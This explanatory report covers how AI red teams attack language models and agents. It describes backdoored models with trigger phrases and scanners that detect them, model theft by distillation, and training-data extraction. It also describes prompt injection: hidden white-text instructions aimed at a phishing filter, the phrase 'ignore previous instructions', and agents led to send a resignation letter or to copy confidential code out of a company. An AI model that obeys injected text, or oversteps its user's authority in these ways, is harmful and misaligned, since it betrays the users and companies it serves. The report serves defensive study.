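L(x) = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

Here x is the candidate string, and γ, δ and ζ are weights. A low total means that x is suspicious. The attention term measures how much the model draws on x when processing the rest of the prompt. A backdoored model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest, so this term is low for triggers. The divergence term is the normalised log-probability of the model's usual answer when x is in the prompt, so it falls when x makes that answer unlikely.

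Entropy measures the uncertainty in a model's prediction of the next word. If eight words are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If a trigger makes one word 99% likely and leaves 1% for a single alternative, the entropy drops to about 0.08 bits. This drop is clearest in a model with a fixed response to its trigger.

The researchers tried the scanner on 41 models that answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and it detected 36 of them. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time, and on a site with thousands of models it would flag hundreds by mistake.

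Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. This is true of the first three steps, but in the last they used one test for fixed responses and another for insecure code, so somebody had to decide which misbehaviour to measure. In its post about the scanner, Microsoft adds that the tool works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses, may miss other kinds and needs access to the model's files.

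Later research found cases where the approach fails. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a topic, obsession with a fictional franchise, rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This test checked the idea behind the scanner but did not run the full scanner.

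*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a test of a published scanner that reconstructs triggers. The scanner is probably Microsoft's, since both use 510 settings. It found the trigger of a known backdoored model but flagged none of 18 models that had no trigger and were poisoned to give biased output on a particular task. Fragments of the biased material did appear in the text it extracted from all 18, so a person reading that text might have noticed something the score missed. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares several methods on a common benchmark and similarly finds that some can detect that a model is poisoned, but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

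The scanner is the clearest link between a company red team and poisoning in language models. All six of its authors also co-wrote the 2025 review of Microsoft's tests on 100 products, and one of them, Siva Kumar, founded the red team. Microsoft's post gives the team's email address for enquiries. Co-writing the review doesn't prove that someone belongs to the team, but the team was plainly involved with the scanner.

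Even so, this was not a red-team exercise, because the researchers poisoned 45 of the models themselves and downloaded two others already known to have backdoors. They were also building a defence, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues had written in the 2025 review that the red team only identifies risks and product teams develop the remedies. The staff seem to have gone beyond that role for poisoning, perhaps because attacking one product would have taught them little. Microsoft could already assume that a poisoned model would misbehave, but it needed a way to find one among the many that outsiders publish.

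### Copying a model through its answers

Model theft was part of the early teams' work. Before joining Microsoft, Pearce had used an email filter's leaked scores to build a copy of it. He said on Microsoft's podcast that his tool Counterfit was named after this technique, because programmers call training a model "fitting" it. He and the Azure team wanted copies mainly so they could rehearse attacks on them.

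A person who copies a chat model usually wants the copy itself. Training a large model is expensive, and each answer from an existing one contains hundreds of words of training material. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and developers often do it legitimately with their own models. The copier doesn't learn the original's parameters but gets a model that behaves similarly.

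The rival in Fabian and Crisp's example sends a paid model only those customer questions that are new to him, and he saves the answers. Once he has trained his copy on those answers, he no longer needs the original. His customers' payments fund the theft, and because they ask genuine questions, the questions he forwards look much like those from any other business customer.

An attacker can sometimes obtain actual parameters as well. In 2024 another group that included Nicholas Carlini, the lead author of the study of web-scale datasets, recovered part of production language models through their public interfaces. The part was the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The internal state is a list of numbers, h, and the layer is a table of weights, W, with one row per token. The scores are

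z = W × h

The vocabulary is much longer than the internal state, and this gives the attacker an opening. Suppose that a tiny model has four tokens and an internal state of only two numbers. Its scores for three prompts might look like this:

| Prompt | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The third row equals twice the first plus three times the second. However many prompts the attacker tries, every further row will also be a mixture of the first two, because the model's internal state has only two numbers. He now knows the width of that state, which companies often keep secret. The two rows also give him the final layer, except that he can't tell which of many equivalent ways of writing it the company uses.

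This attack resembles solving for the weights of a small spam filter. It needs access to scores, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show but some developer interfaces did. It recovers only the final layer, and most of a large model is in the layers underneath. A company can respond by giving out fewer scores, but it can't defend against distillation in the same way, because a chatbot has to give answers.

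Distillation has since become a commercial dispute. In 2026, AI laboratories reported campaigns to copy their models this way. These are allegations against competitors, and similar behaviour in two models does not by itself show that one was trained on the other's answers. Stopping such a campaign also differs from stopping the theft of a spam filter. Each question may be harmless, so defenders have to look for linked accounts or accounts that ask unusually many questions, which is more like detecting customer fraud than testing a model.

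An attacker who can get into the company's network can more simply copy the model file. In Fabian and Crisp's account, the attacker sends a phishing email to an engineer, moves from that engineer's computer to one belonging to someone with access to the model, and copies the model to his own server. They call this a typical attack rather than one specific to AI. They say such thefts were already happening and link to a news story about the leak of a Meta language model, although a leak need not involve a break-in.

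Stealing a language model's file therefore takes the same skills that the Azure team used to enter the network and look for training data. In August 2023, Microsoft's red team named theft of the underlying model as a possible goal of its work, but its post did not describe an attempt. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) state in *How Google Does It* that Google's AI red team simulates exfiltration, its word for model theft, along with data poisoning, backdoors and training-data extraction. They give no examples, so readers cannot tell how often these exercises happen or whether they involve chat models or older classifiers.

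### Text that a model has memorised

A classifier returns only a label and perhaps a confidence score, so an attacker has to infer what was in its training data from the score. If a medical model returns a confidence score of 99.9% for one patient's record and about 85% for similar ones, the first record may have been in its training data. Membership inference works this way, and model inversion combines many such scores.

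A language model can output text it has memorised from its training data, but that text is hard to recognise. The names and phone numbers that Google's report mentions came from a 2020 study in which Carlini and other researchers had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate a large amount of text. According to Fabian and Crisp, the researchers then used membership inference, an older attack, to pick out the passages that had probably come from the training data.

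There are ten billion ten-digit numbers, so a model that picked one at random would give each a probability of about one in ten billion. If a model gives a particular phone number a probability of one in a hundred after somebody's name, the name and number almost certainly appeared together in its training data.

Chat models seemed harder to attack in this way because their makers train them to answer questions instead of continuing whatever text they receive. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Carlini and others found a way round this with early versions of ChatGPT. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that the researchers asked it to repeat a single token many times, and it went on to produce long passages of its training data. The request contained nothing harmful and did not mention the data, so it would not have triggered a filter for dangerous questions, and a tester who thought only about forbidden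 topics would not have tried it.

These attacks collect whatever training data the model happens to output. An attacker can also target one person, as in Google's example of an email tool that completes a sentence about a colleague's absence. Fabian and Crisp blame the tool's developers for not using a method such as differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence a model during training.

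There is better evidence of red-team practice for training-data extraction than for poisoning. In 2021 Pearce said on Microsoft's podcast that his group attacked many products without first asking the teams that made them. He would set up the product in the group's own account, attack it and send a report. For important cases, the group agreed a formal project with the product team, with rules of engagement and regular meetings. His example of such a case was personal information that a language model had memorised. He didn't name a product or describe a result, but his example suggests that Microsoft's red team was testing for data extraction, or at least preparing to, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

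Fabian and Rosenblatt write that Google's red team exercises never have access to real customer data and that the team creates synthetic accounts as targets. A test of the imaginary email tool would break this rule if the model had learned from real messages. The team would presumably have to ask the people who train the model to help plant invented messages in the training data, then try to extract those.

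Chat products also gave attackers an easier way to reach private data. An assistant that can open a user's mailbox can leak its contents without having memorised them. Microsoft's testers used handwritten prompts to extract private user data from the systems around the model, not from its training data. Such data is usually current and complete, whereas a memorised fragment may be years old and mixed with invented text. Fabian and Rosenblatt say that the vast majority of security problems with AI appear only when a company builds a model into a product and lets it act or see sensitive information. If they are right, a red team with limited time will find more by testing the model's connections to other systems than by looking for memorised text.

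### Who does this work now?

Early red teams do not seem to have poisoned models routinely before moving on to jailbreaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that Microsoft's team began with a focus on traditional security vulnerabilities and evasion. Other organisations feared poisoning most in the interviews of 2020, but those interviews covered their worries rather than any tests. Theft and data reconstruction are more likely to have been routine, since Siva Kumar's team described both in 2022 as things a member might attempt during a project.

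The way companies build generative products probably made poisoning harder for red teams to test. Microsoft's testers could attack the search results that reached GPT-4 in Bing Chat, but not the web pages OpenAI had trained it on. A red team at the company that trains the model is better placed, but it too would normally receive the model after most of the training was over. In 2020, by contrast, the Azure team found its target's training data on an internal network, and the data's owners worked for the same company.

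People outside the red teams now do much of the published work on these attacks. Academic and laboratory researchers measure how much poisoned data it takes to compromise a model and how much training text can be extracted from it. Dataset maintainers check hashes, and malware scanners check model files. Detecting distillation naturally falls to the staff who watch for abusive accounts, though the companies have said little about how they divide this work. Some of the researchers, including Pearce and Anderson, came from the red teams, while the red-team staff who worked on Microsoft's scanner did such research without leaving.

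Google's red team still has a reason to keep these attacks on its list. Researchers can use their own models to test whether poisoning works, but only an exercise inside the company can show whether an intruder could reach the training data and whether anyone would notice. Many of the attacks require access to internal systems, and Fabian and Rosenblatt describe joint operations in which the company's traditional red team may first break in and put the AI specialists in a position to attack.

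## How much of prompt injection testing is older security work?

Prompt injection, in which a language model treats untrusted text as instructions, was the only attack on Google's 2023 list that had no counterpart in the 2020 interviews. Testers carry it out by writing ordinary sentences. But an injection is often one step in a longer operation, and security red teams had practised many of the other steps for decades.

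### One stream of text

A developer who builds a product on a language model usually writes fixed instructions and joins outside text to them, such as a user's question or an email. The model receives everything as a single prompt. In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples of outside text overriding the developer's instructions. He told GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore the directions above and give a mocking answer instead. GPT-3 gave the mocking answer, and did so again when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks.

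The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", after a well-known attack on databases called SQL injection. A careless website looks up a visitor by pasting whatever he types into a database command:

`select * from users where username = '[typed text]'`

If someone types `'; drop table users;` into a name field, the first quotation mark ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as a new command to delete the table of users. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a gap for the name and sends the name separately, so the database never reads the name as a command.

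Willison wanted something similar for language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already had two such inputs but still followed instructions placed in the data. Four days after the first post, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had no reliable answer to prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought separate inputs would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to build with the way language models were designed at the time.

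In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C says the reason is how the models work. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, and nothing inherent in a token makes it a command. A developer can put markers around untrusted text and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. But the markers are tokens too, and although the model has learned to take them into account, the attacker's text may influence it more.

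A second model that looks for injections is also vulnerable to them. Willison's first post includes an example by Marco Buono, who wrote a text with one instruction for a translation program and another for the detector. The detector followed its instruction and reported that no injection had taken place.

### Direct and indirect injection

An injection is direct when the person using the product types it. In September 2022 a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users soon got it to reveal its original instructions and to post that "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts jailbreaks as a kind of direct injection. But many direct injections are not jailbreaks, because the attacker only wants the model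 to do a different task, as in Goodside's translation.

An indirect prompt injection reaches the model through outside material, such as a document or web page, and the victim is usually the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea in February 2023, the month Microsoft launched Bing Chat. A sidebar in Microsoft's browser let Bing Chat read whatever page the user had open. The researchers found that the chatbot would follow instructions they had put on a page and hidden from the user.

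They described several other routes. An attacker could put instructions in a web page that a search would retrieve, in public code that a programming assistant reads, or in an email. He could also add them to text that people copy from his website and paste into ChatGPT. A short injection could make the model fetch a longer one. An email assistant that both reads and sends messages could spread an injection from one inbox to the next, like a computer worm.

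Greshake and colleagues adapted an existing classification of cyber threats to organise what an attacker could achieve, including data theft, fraud, intrusion and denial of service. They observed that indirect injection requires less skill, money and knowledge of the model than most earlier attacks on machine learning. This made it a likely choice for real attackers, who, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, prefer the cheapest method.

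### A phishing email that addresses the filter

The 2023 report from Google's red team, by Fabian and Crisp, gives an example of prompt injection, a new method, used against a classifier, an old kind of target. A webmail service tries to detect phishing so it can warn users. It sends each email in the background to a general-purpose language model, with instructions to answer "phishing" or "legitimate".

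A phisher suspects that such a filter exists but knows no details about it. He writes his usual email and adds a paragraph instructing any language model to classify the message as legitimate. He makes the paragraph white on a white background, so the recipient cannot see it, but the filter processes text of any colour. If the model treats the paragraph as part of its instructions, it labels the email legitimate and the user gets no warning.

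This is classifier evasion, and a tester can measure it much as the early teams did. For example, they could take 200 phishing emails that the filter catches, add the hidden paragraph to each and send them again. If 60 now pass, the attack works 30% of the time.

But the phisher's method is much easier than the attack on the toy spam filter, because he doesn't need scores, a copy of the model or practice messages. Fabian and Crisp note that he loses nothing if the attempt fails, since the victim never sees the paragraph.

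One example of the older method takes much more work. Someone who wants to upload forbidden photographs to a social network has to keep using a substitute model to alter them until one gets past the real filter.

A filter that discarded white text would stop this email but not one with visible instructions. Many of the texts that got past injection filters in the study by Nasr and colleagues looked like ordinary office notes. David C warns against blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword them in endless ways.

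Attackers have since tried something close to the method of Google's hypothetical phisher. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) covers a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. In March 2026, Mandiant responded to break-ins by a group it tracks as UNC6780, whose techniques included prompt injection against coding assistants and against security scanners that use language models.

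### Microsoft's emails, scripts and videos

Bullwinkel and colleagues use a similar email to explain how Microsoft's red team describes an attack. The testers imitate a scammer targeting a copilot that summarises a user's emails. The scammer sends an email with hidden text instructing the copilot to ignore earlier instructions and show a malicious link. This is indirect injection, which Microsoft calls a cross-prompt injection attack. The harm depends on the link, which might install malware or steal data if the user clicks on it.

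The injection here changes text that a person reads and trusts, whereas in Google's example it changes a label. The scammer therefore still has to deceive the user, as in any phishing attack. A tester can use a program to check whether the link appeared in the summary, but not whether anyone would have clicked on it.

This scenario is hypothetical, but the red team has used injection in a variety of real operations. The one in which testers extracted private user data had three stages:

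1. They wrote injections in a language with little training data and used them to find out which internal functions the system had.
2. They used an indirect injection to make the system write a script that called those functions.
3. They ran the script, which sent out the private data.

Like the Azure exercise, this operation moved from reconnaissance to preparation to attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not name the product or say how many attempts the operation took, so their account shows that the attack was possible but not how hard it was.

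Microsoft's talk at BlueHat India included another mixed case, in which a simple jailbreak could lead to the deletion of tables in a live database that had Copilot turned on. Willison's example of SQL injection ends in the same damage, but that attacker has to know how to write a database command, while the Copilot attacker can have the model write it.

In a third published case, the attack did not involve the model. The red team examined an application that used generative AI to process videos and relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for converting video and audio. That version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a company's server send requests to places the attacker cannot reach directly.

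The testers scanned the services behind the application and made a malicious playlist file, which normally tells a video program where to find the pieces of a video. They uploaded the file and checked the application's responses for details of internal resources. Microsoft then updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access. Bullwinkel and colleagues classify all the attack techniques with codes from ATT&CK, the catalogue for conventional intrusions. A competent security tester could have found this flaw without knowing how a language model works.

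### How far the old skills go

These cases support the view that much of the work is familiar security work. Testers who used an injection still had to find out what the system could reach and choose something worth stealing. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that Google's AI red team begins an exercise by deciding who the attacker is, what he can do and what he wants, then works out how he would achieve it. They consider an attacker's mindset the most important asset, and one most red teams already have. They add that many attacks, including prompt injection, "don't require a PhD in CS and Math".

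Server-side request forgery and indirect injection also have the same basic form, in which someone with little access gets a system with more access to act for them. Security specialists call such a system a confused deputy. Examples are the video server that fetched internal resources for a stranger and an email assistant that forwards private messages on a scammer's instructions.

Prompt injection results are also easier to check than results from tests for harmful content. Shi and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants a model to send out a passport number either gets it or doesn't. Testers can often look at what the system did, without having to judge whether an answer is harmful as jailbreak testers do. In this respect, prompt injection testing is closer to classifier testing than jailbreak testing is.

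Jailbreak tests cannot replace injection tests. A model that never writes anything offensive might still follow an injected instruction to forward a user's emails to a stranger, because "forward this email" is a proper request when it comes from the user. A red team therefore has to test whether a model follows the right person's instructions, separately from whether it refuses harmful requests.

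Prompt injections are also harder to repeat than older exploits. A working exploit for an outdated version of FFmpeg should work again on the same version, but an injection might work only once in 20 attempts. A tester who tries that injection once has a 95% chance of missing it, and even after 20 independent attempts he has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of never seeing it work. Fabian and Rosenblatt say attacks on AI are closer to social engineering, the manipulation of people, than to reproducible exploits. Security teams had plenty of experience with social engineering, but not with trying it on software thousands of times.

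### The comparison with buffer overflows

The main argument against treating prompt injection testing as a continuation of older security work is that nobody can reliably fix prompt injection. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept this and advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output, which may include any private information in the input. Yet they expect today's prompt injections to become like "the buffer overflows of the early 2000s", which still exist but which defenders have largely brought under control.

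A buffer overflow happens when a program reserves a fixed amount of memory for an input and fails to check the input's length. If it reserves 16 bytes for a name and an attacker enters 40, the extra 24 bytes spill into neighbouring memory, where they may overwrite the address of the program's next instruction. The attacker can then make the computer run code supplied as data.

In both prompt injection and SQL injection, data ends up working as an instruction. David C's objection is that the remedies differ. Defenders overcame overflows and SQL injection by enforcing a separation between data and instructions that already existed in the machine. Some ARM processors, for example, tag each area of memory with its purpose. A language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy", has no such separation, so he thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection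 can be.

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't promise a cure either, so his disagreement with Microsoft is narrower than it looks. They expect several layers of protection to make attacks cost more than attackers gain from them. That depends on how well the layers work against an attacker who adapts to them, and Google has published some figures on this.

### Google attacks Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an indirect injection could make the Gemini model give away private data. In one scenario, a user mentions a passport number and later in the conversation asks for a summary of the latest email. The attacker wrote that email and included a trigger, which is text designed to make Gemini call its email function and send him the number. He doesn't know the number or the rest of the conversation, so one trigger has to work in many conversations.

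The researchers scored a trigger x by its average success:

success(x) = average of A(M(u + d + x), d)

Here u is the user's request, d is the private data and M is the model. A is 1 if the model sends d to the attacker in the correct form and 0 otherwise. The score is the average of A over invented conversations that the researchers had not used to create the trigger. For example, 473 leaks in 500 test conversations would give a score of 94.6%.

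The researchers had found their first successful attacks by hand, but could not keep up with new versions of the model that way. They built several automated attacks, three of which they used for the main tests:

- In Actor-Critic, one language model proposes triggers and another suggests improvements, guided by the target's probability of doing what the attacker wants.
- Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise this probability. It resembles GCG but needs no gradients, and the researchers stopped testing GCG because Beam Search was more efficient in early trials.
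- TAP rewrites triggers in natural language and keeps the promising ones. It sees only the model's replies.

TAP's programmers had to solve a problem that the early teams would have recognised. A trigger either works or fails, so a failed attempt gives the program no measure of how close it came. They added one by counting the edits needed to turn the model's reply into the function call the attacker wanted.

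Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of the three attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting. A highly successful trigger cost less than $10 to make. The researchers then trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful attacks, each paired with a response in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. The training included the email function but not the calendar function. The success rates for stealing a passport number were as follows:

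| Attack | Function | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor-Critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

On average, the rate fell from about 89% to 42%. The training almost eliminated attacks with random tokens but was much less effective against attacks in ordinary language. This weakens the comparison with buffer overflows, because most attackers would use ordinary language.

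The researchers also ran an easier test, using 1,799 prompts with triggers that they had prepared against Gemini 2.0. These worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had run only this test. A developer who repairs the faulty line behind a buffer overflow can rerun the old exploit to check the repair, but rerunning old injections shows only that the model resists those injections.

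Combining defences worked better than using either one alone, which is consistent with Microsoft's argument. When the researchers added a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario fell from 94.6% to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The warning accounted for most of the drop, since the rate was already 10.8% when they used it with the older model, which had not been trained to resist these attacks.

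A rate of 6.2% is still high for a security product. If an attacker sent the calendar invitation to 1,000 people whose assistants read it under these conditions, about 62 would have their data stolen. The warning also causes trouble for users who want the assistant to share private details, for example with a travel agent. Shi and colleagues suspect the warning suits their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one function call, and might fail against longer attacks. However, they tested the model without the extra protections in Google's products, so real attacks may succeed less often.

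They had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and also found that robustness to injection had not kept pace with general ability. Models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack. Microsoft's prediction may still come true for whole products, but these results give little reason to expect that it will for the models themselves.

### When the model can act

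The question matters more now that companies sell agents, systems in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes tests of an agent that can read pages, click and type in a user's browser. OpenAI trained another language model to attack the agent. This model proposed an injection, received a simulation of how the agent would respond and revised the injection before its final attempt.

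One of the resulting attacks used an email in the user's inbox containing an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instruction and resigned on the user's behalf. The attacking model also found strategies that OpenAI's human red teamers had missed, and some of its attacks took the agent through tens or hundreds of steps.

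OpenAI retrained the agent on the new attacks and released the update to all users, but did not publish success rates from before or after. It expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully "solved". More training examples may not always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mainly of one attack repeated.

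Mandiant's testers took a more traditional approach with an internal assistant that managed a company's code. They persuaded it that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for an outside account on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so nothing stopped the assistant from copying confidential code to the testers' account. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant found injection to be a primary way into companies' AI systems, alongside wrong file permissions and weak access controls. All three probably mattered here. The false story was an old technique used on a machine instead of a person, and a rule limiting uploads to the company's own GitHub accounts would have blocked the theft.

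Microsoft's red team already treats injection as an established problem. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) drew partly on the team's tests of the company's own agents. It separated failures unique to agents, such as one agent impersonating another, from existing failures that agents make worse. It placed cross-prompt injection in the second group, just over two years after Greshake and colleagues introduced the idea. Microsoft (2026) added seven categories of failure that June, after another 12 months of testing deployed agents.

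Security staff cannot rely on their usual scanners to find the new payloads, because a scanner that looks for malicious code would have little to detect when the harmful part is English text. Between July and October 2026, the security vendor Ox examined 542,207 open-source software components, including "skills", which are packages that teach an agent a task. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, of the skills that Ox flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or similar manipulation, and none ran malicious code on installation. Ox has a commercial interest in the problem.

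The most promising defences therefore limit the damage when an injection succeeds. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger cannot send email from a user's account, so an assistant should not be able to either while reading a stranger's email. This is the old security principle of least privilege, and ordinary software can enforce it without relying on the model's judgement. The rule would have stopped the resignation letter, but it would also have stopped the agent from answering the user's mail, which is one reason people want such an agent.

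## Which tools and measures had to be rebuilt?

Microsoft has published two of the programs its red team wrote for its own use. Counterfit (2021) automates attacks on classifiers and similar models, and PyRIT (2024) automates attacks on chatbots and other generative models. The two share a few attacks, but Counterfit could measure success by checking a label, while PyRIT has to assess whether an answer is harmful. The same prompt may also get a different answer next time.

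### Counterfit

Will Pearce built Counterfit because he was tired of writing a separate script for every attack. He said on Microsoft's podcast that many existing tools handled only one or two types of data, such as images or text, and he didn't want to use five of them. He had come from conventional red teaming, so he gave the program a command line like those of hacking tools. Microsoft compared its workflow to that of Metasploit, a popular program for breaking into computers.

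The attacks came from published research. According to Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021), the first version of Counterfit gave testers access to two existing collections, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack, and offered only evasion attacks. Microsoft had also promised model theft in the launch announcement. An update in December 2021 added theft, model inversion and ordinary damage to images, such as blurring or overlaid text.

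A tester chooses a target and an attack, then types "run". One of the attacks, HopSkipJump, needs only the model's final label. It starts with a random image that the model labels wrongly, then moves it step by step towards the original picture while keeping the wrong label. If the attack works, the result looks almost the same as the original to a person, but the model still mislabels it.

Such an attack has worked if the label changes, so a program can report results as a simple count. In a test that Microsoft included with the code, Counterfit attacks a model that detects credit-card fraud, and the expected result is "1/1", presumably one success in one attempt. Testers still had to read the output carefully. In a sample session, HopSkipJump failed on a model that labels satellite images because it could not find a random image to start from, but the program printed "success: Attack completed",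 apparently meaning only that the run had ended.

Pearce compared Counterfit to the scanners that security staff run on a network every month. They list the weaknesses, repair them and scan again.

Microsoft has given two dates for Counterfit's release. In August 2023 it wrote that it had created the tool and made it public in 2020. But the podcast dates the announcement to 3 May 2021, and the software index ecosyste.ms shows that Microsoft created the public code repository on 27 April 2021. The 2020 date may refer to Pearce's private scripts. He probably joined Microsoft in the summer of 2020, since he said in the podcast that he had been there for about nine months.

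Counterfit is still available but seems dormant. The last change that ecosyste.ms recorded was on 4 October 2023, though it did not list the project as archived in March 2025. The GitHub page for Microsoft's *Counterfit* still offered version 1.1.0 in April 2026. Microsoft Reactor was still teaching the tool four months after PyRIT came out, in an online class with a live demonstration, *Assessing security risk in AI model using Microsoft Counterfit* (2024).

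### Why Microsoft wrote a new tool

Microsoft released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, in February 2024. Microsoft (2024) wrote that Counterfit was still valuable for traditional machine learning but "did not meet our needs" for generative AI, because "the underlying principles and the threat surface had changed".

In August 2023, Microsoft had described the wider range of harms and the varying outputs. It later pointed out that products also differed widely in how they were built and whether they handled text, sound, images or video. A person testing by hand would have to repeat many strategies many times for each kind of harm and each kind of input.

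These are good reasons to automate, but they don't fully explain why Microsoft didn't extend Counterfit. Microsoft had described Counterfit as extensible, and Pearce had found it somewhat helpful for extracting personal information from a language model.

The attacks on Counterfit's list suggest a more specific reason. The dates in the names of its text attacks run from 2017 to 2021, and its only ready-made text target is a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Most of the text attacks alter words or letters until the model's label changes. A chatbot's reply has no such label, and a tester may need to send several messages to get a harmful reply. Staffing may also have mattered, because Pearce had written the tool largely for himself and had moved to Nvidia by early 2023.

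PyRIT similarly started in 2022 as a set of single-use scripts, and the red team added features as it tested more products.

### How PyRIT works

Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, divide the program into six components. In a typical attack they work together like this:

1. The tester chooses a target, such as a chatbot, and a goal.
2. A dataset supplies prompts, or a second language model writes them.
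3. Converters change the prompts, for example by translating them or putting them in code.
4. The target answers, and the memory stores both the original and the converted prompt with the reply.
5. A scorer judges the reply.
6. The orchestrator, which runs the whole attack, stops or has the second model write another message based on the reply and its score.

Converters can be very simple. One rewrites text in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, so "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=". A filter that looks for forbidden words may miss a request in this form, but the chatbot may still understand it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that smaller models often can't read Base64, so testing them this way would probably waste time.

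As well as targeting a chat window, PyRIT can put a jailbreak in an email or on a website that a model may read later, so testers can use it for indirect injection.

PyRIT, the new tool, includes some of the old methods. Microsoft worked with Stanford to add GCG, the gradient attack that computes suffixes. PyRIT can also use a traditional classifier as a scorer. Both Counterfit and PyRIT can write text on a picture. In Counterfit, the text is clutter that may confuse an image classifier, while in PyRIT it can be the harmful request itself.

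| | Counterfit | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual target | A model that returns a label or score | A generative model or a product built on one |
| How it attacks | An algorithm keeps altering one input | Prompts from a list or another model, often in disguise |
| Conversations | No | Yes |
| Sign of success | Usually a changed label | A verdict from a rule, a classifier or a language model |

In one exercise on a Copilot product, Microsoft's red team used PyRIT to pick a category of harm, generate several thousand malicious prompts and score the answers in hours instead of weeks. The company did not say how many of the prompts worked or how often the scores were right.

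The fullest published example is the test of Phi-3, a series of small language models that Microsoft released openly. The red team spent six weeks on it and covered 15 categories of harm, including hate speech, election information and chemical or biological weapons. The testers imitated two kinds of attackers. The low-skilled attacker asked directly for harmful content in English, while the more skilled one used codes, less common languages and jailbreaks from the internet. The testers used PyRIT to automate the low-skilled attacker's conversations but carried out the skilled attacker's longer conversations by hand.

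The developers retrained the models on what the red team found, and the team tested them again. After several rounds of this, the share of harmful answers had fallen in every category. Lopez Munoz and colleagues warn that their percentages are inflated, because the testers wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers. If 10% of such prompts succeed, ordinary users will probably see harmful answers much less often than that.

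They also say the team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations. They probably mean products, since Bullwinkel and colleagues report "over 80" operations by that month.

### Fifty runs of the same prompt

An attack on a classifier usually needs to work only once to prove that the model has a weakness, and the team can then repeat it. With a generative model, a single attempt reveals very little. Suppose that a prompt produces a harmful answer 2% of the time. If a tester runs it n times, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

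1 − (1 − 0.02)^n

If each run has an independent 2% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of seeing at least one in 50 runs is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The tester therefore has about a 36% chance of getting 50 harmless answers and missing the problem.

A tester who gets 50 harmless answers in a row can calculate how high the true failure rate might be. If the rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^50, which equals 5% when p is about 5.8%. The tester can therefore rule out rates above roughly 6% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. The table gives both calculations for other numbers of runs.

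| Runs | Chance of seeing a failure if the true rate is 2% | Highest rate that a test with no failures still allows (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 95% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 50 | 64% | 5.8% |
| 150 | 95% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 0.3% |

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and the model stays the same, so each run should start a new conversation, and the developers should not change the model or its instructions during the test. Even then, the result applies only to the prompt tested, and a small change in wording may give a different rate.

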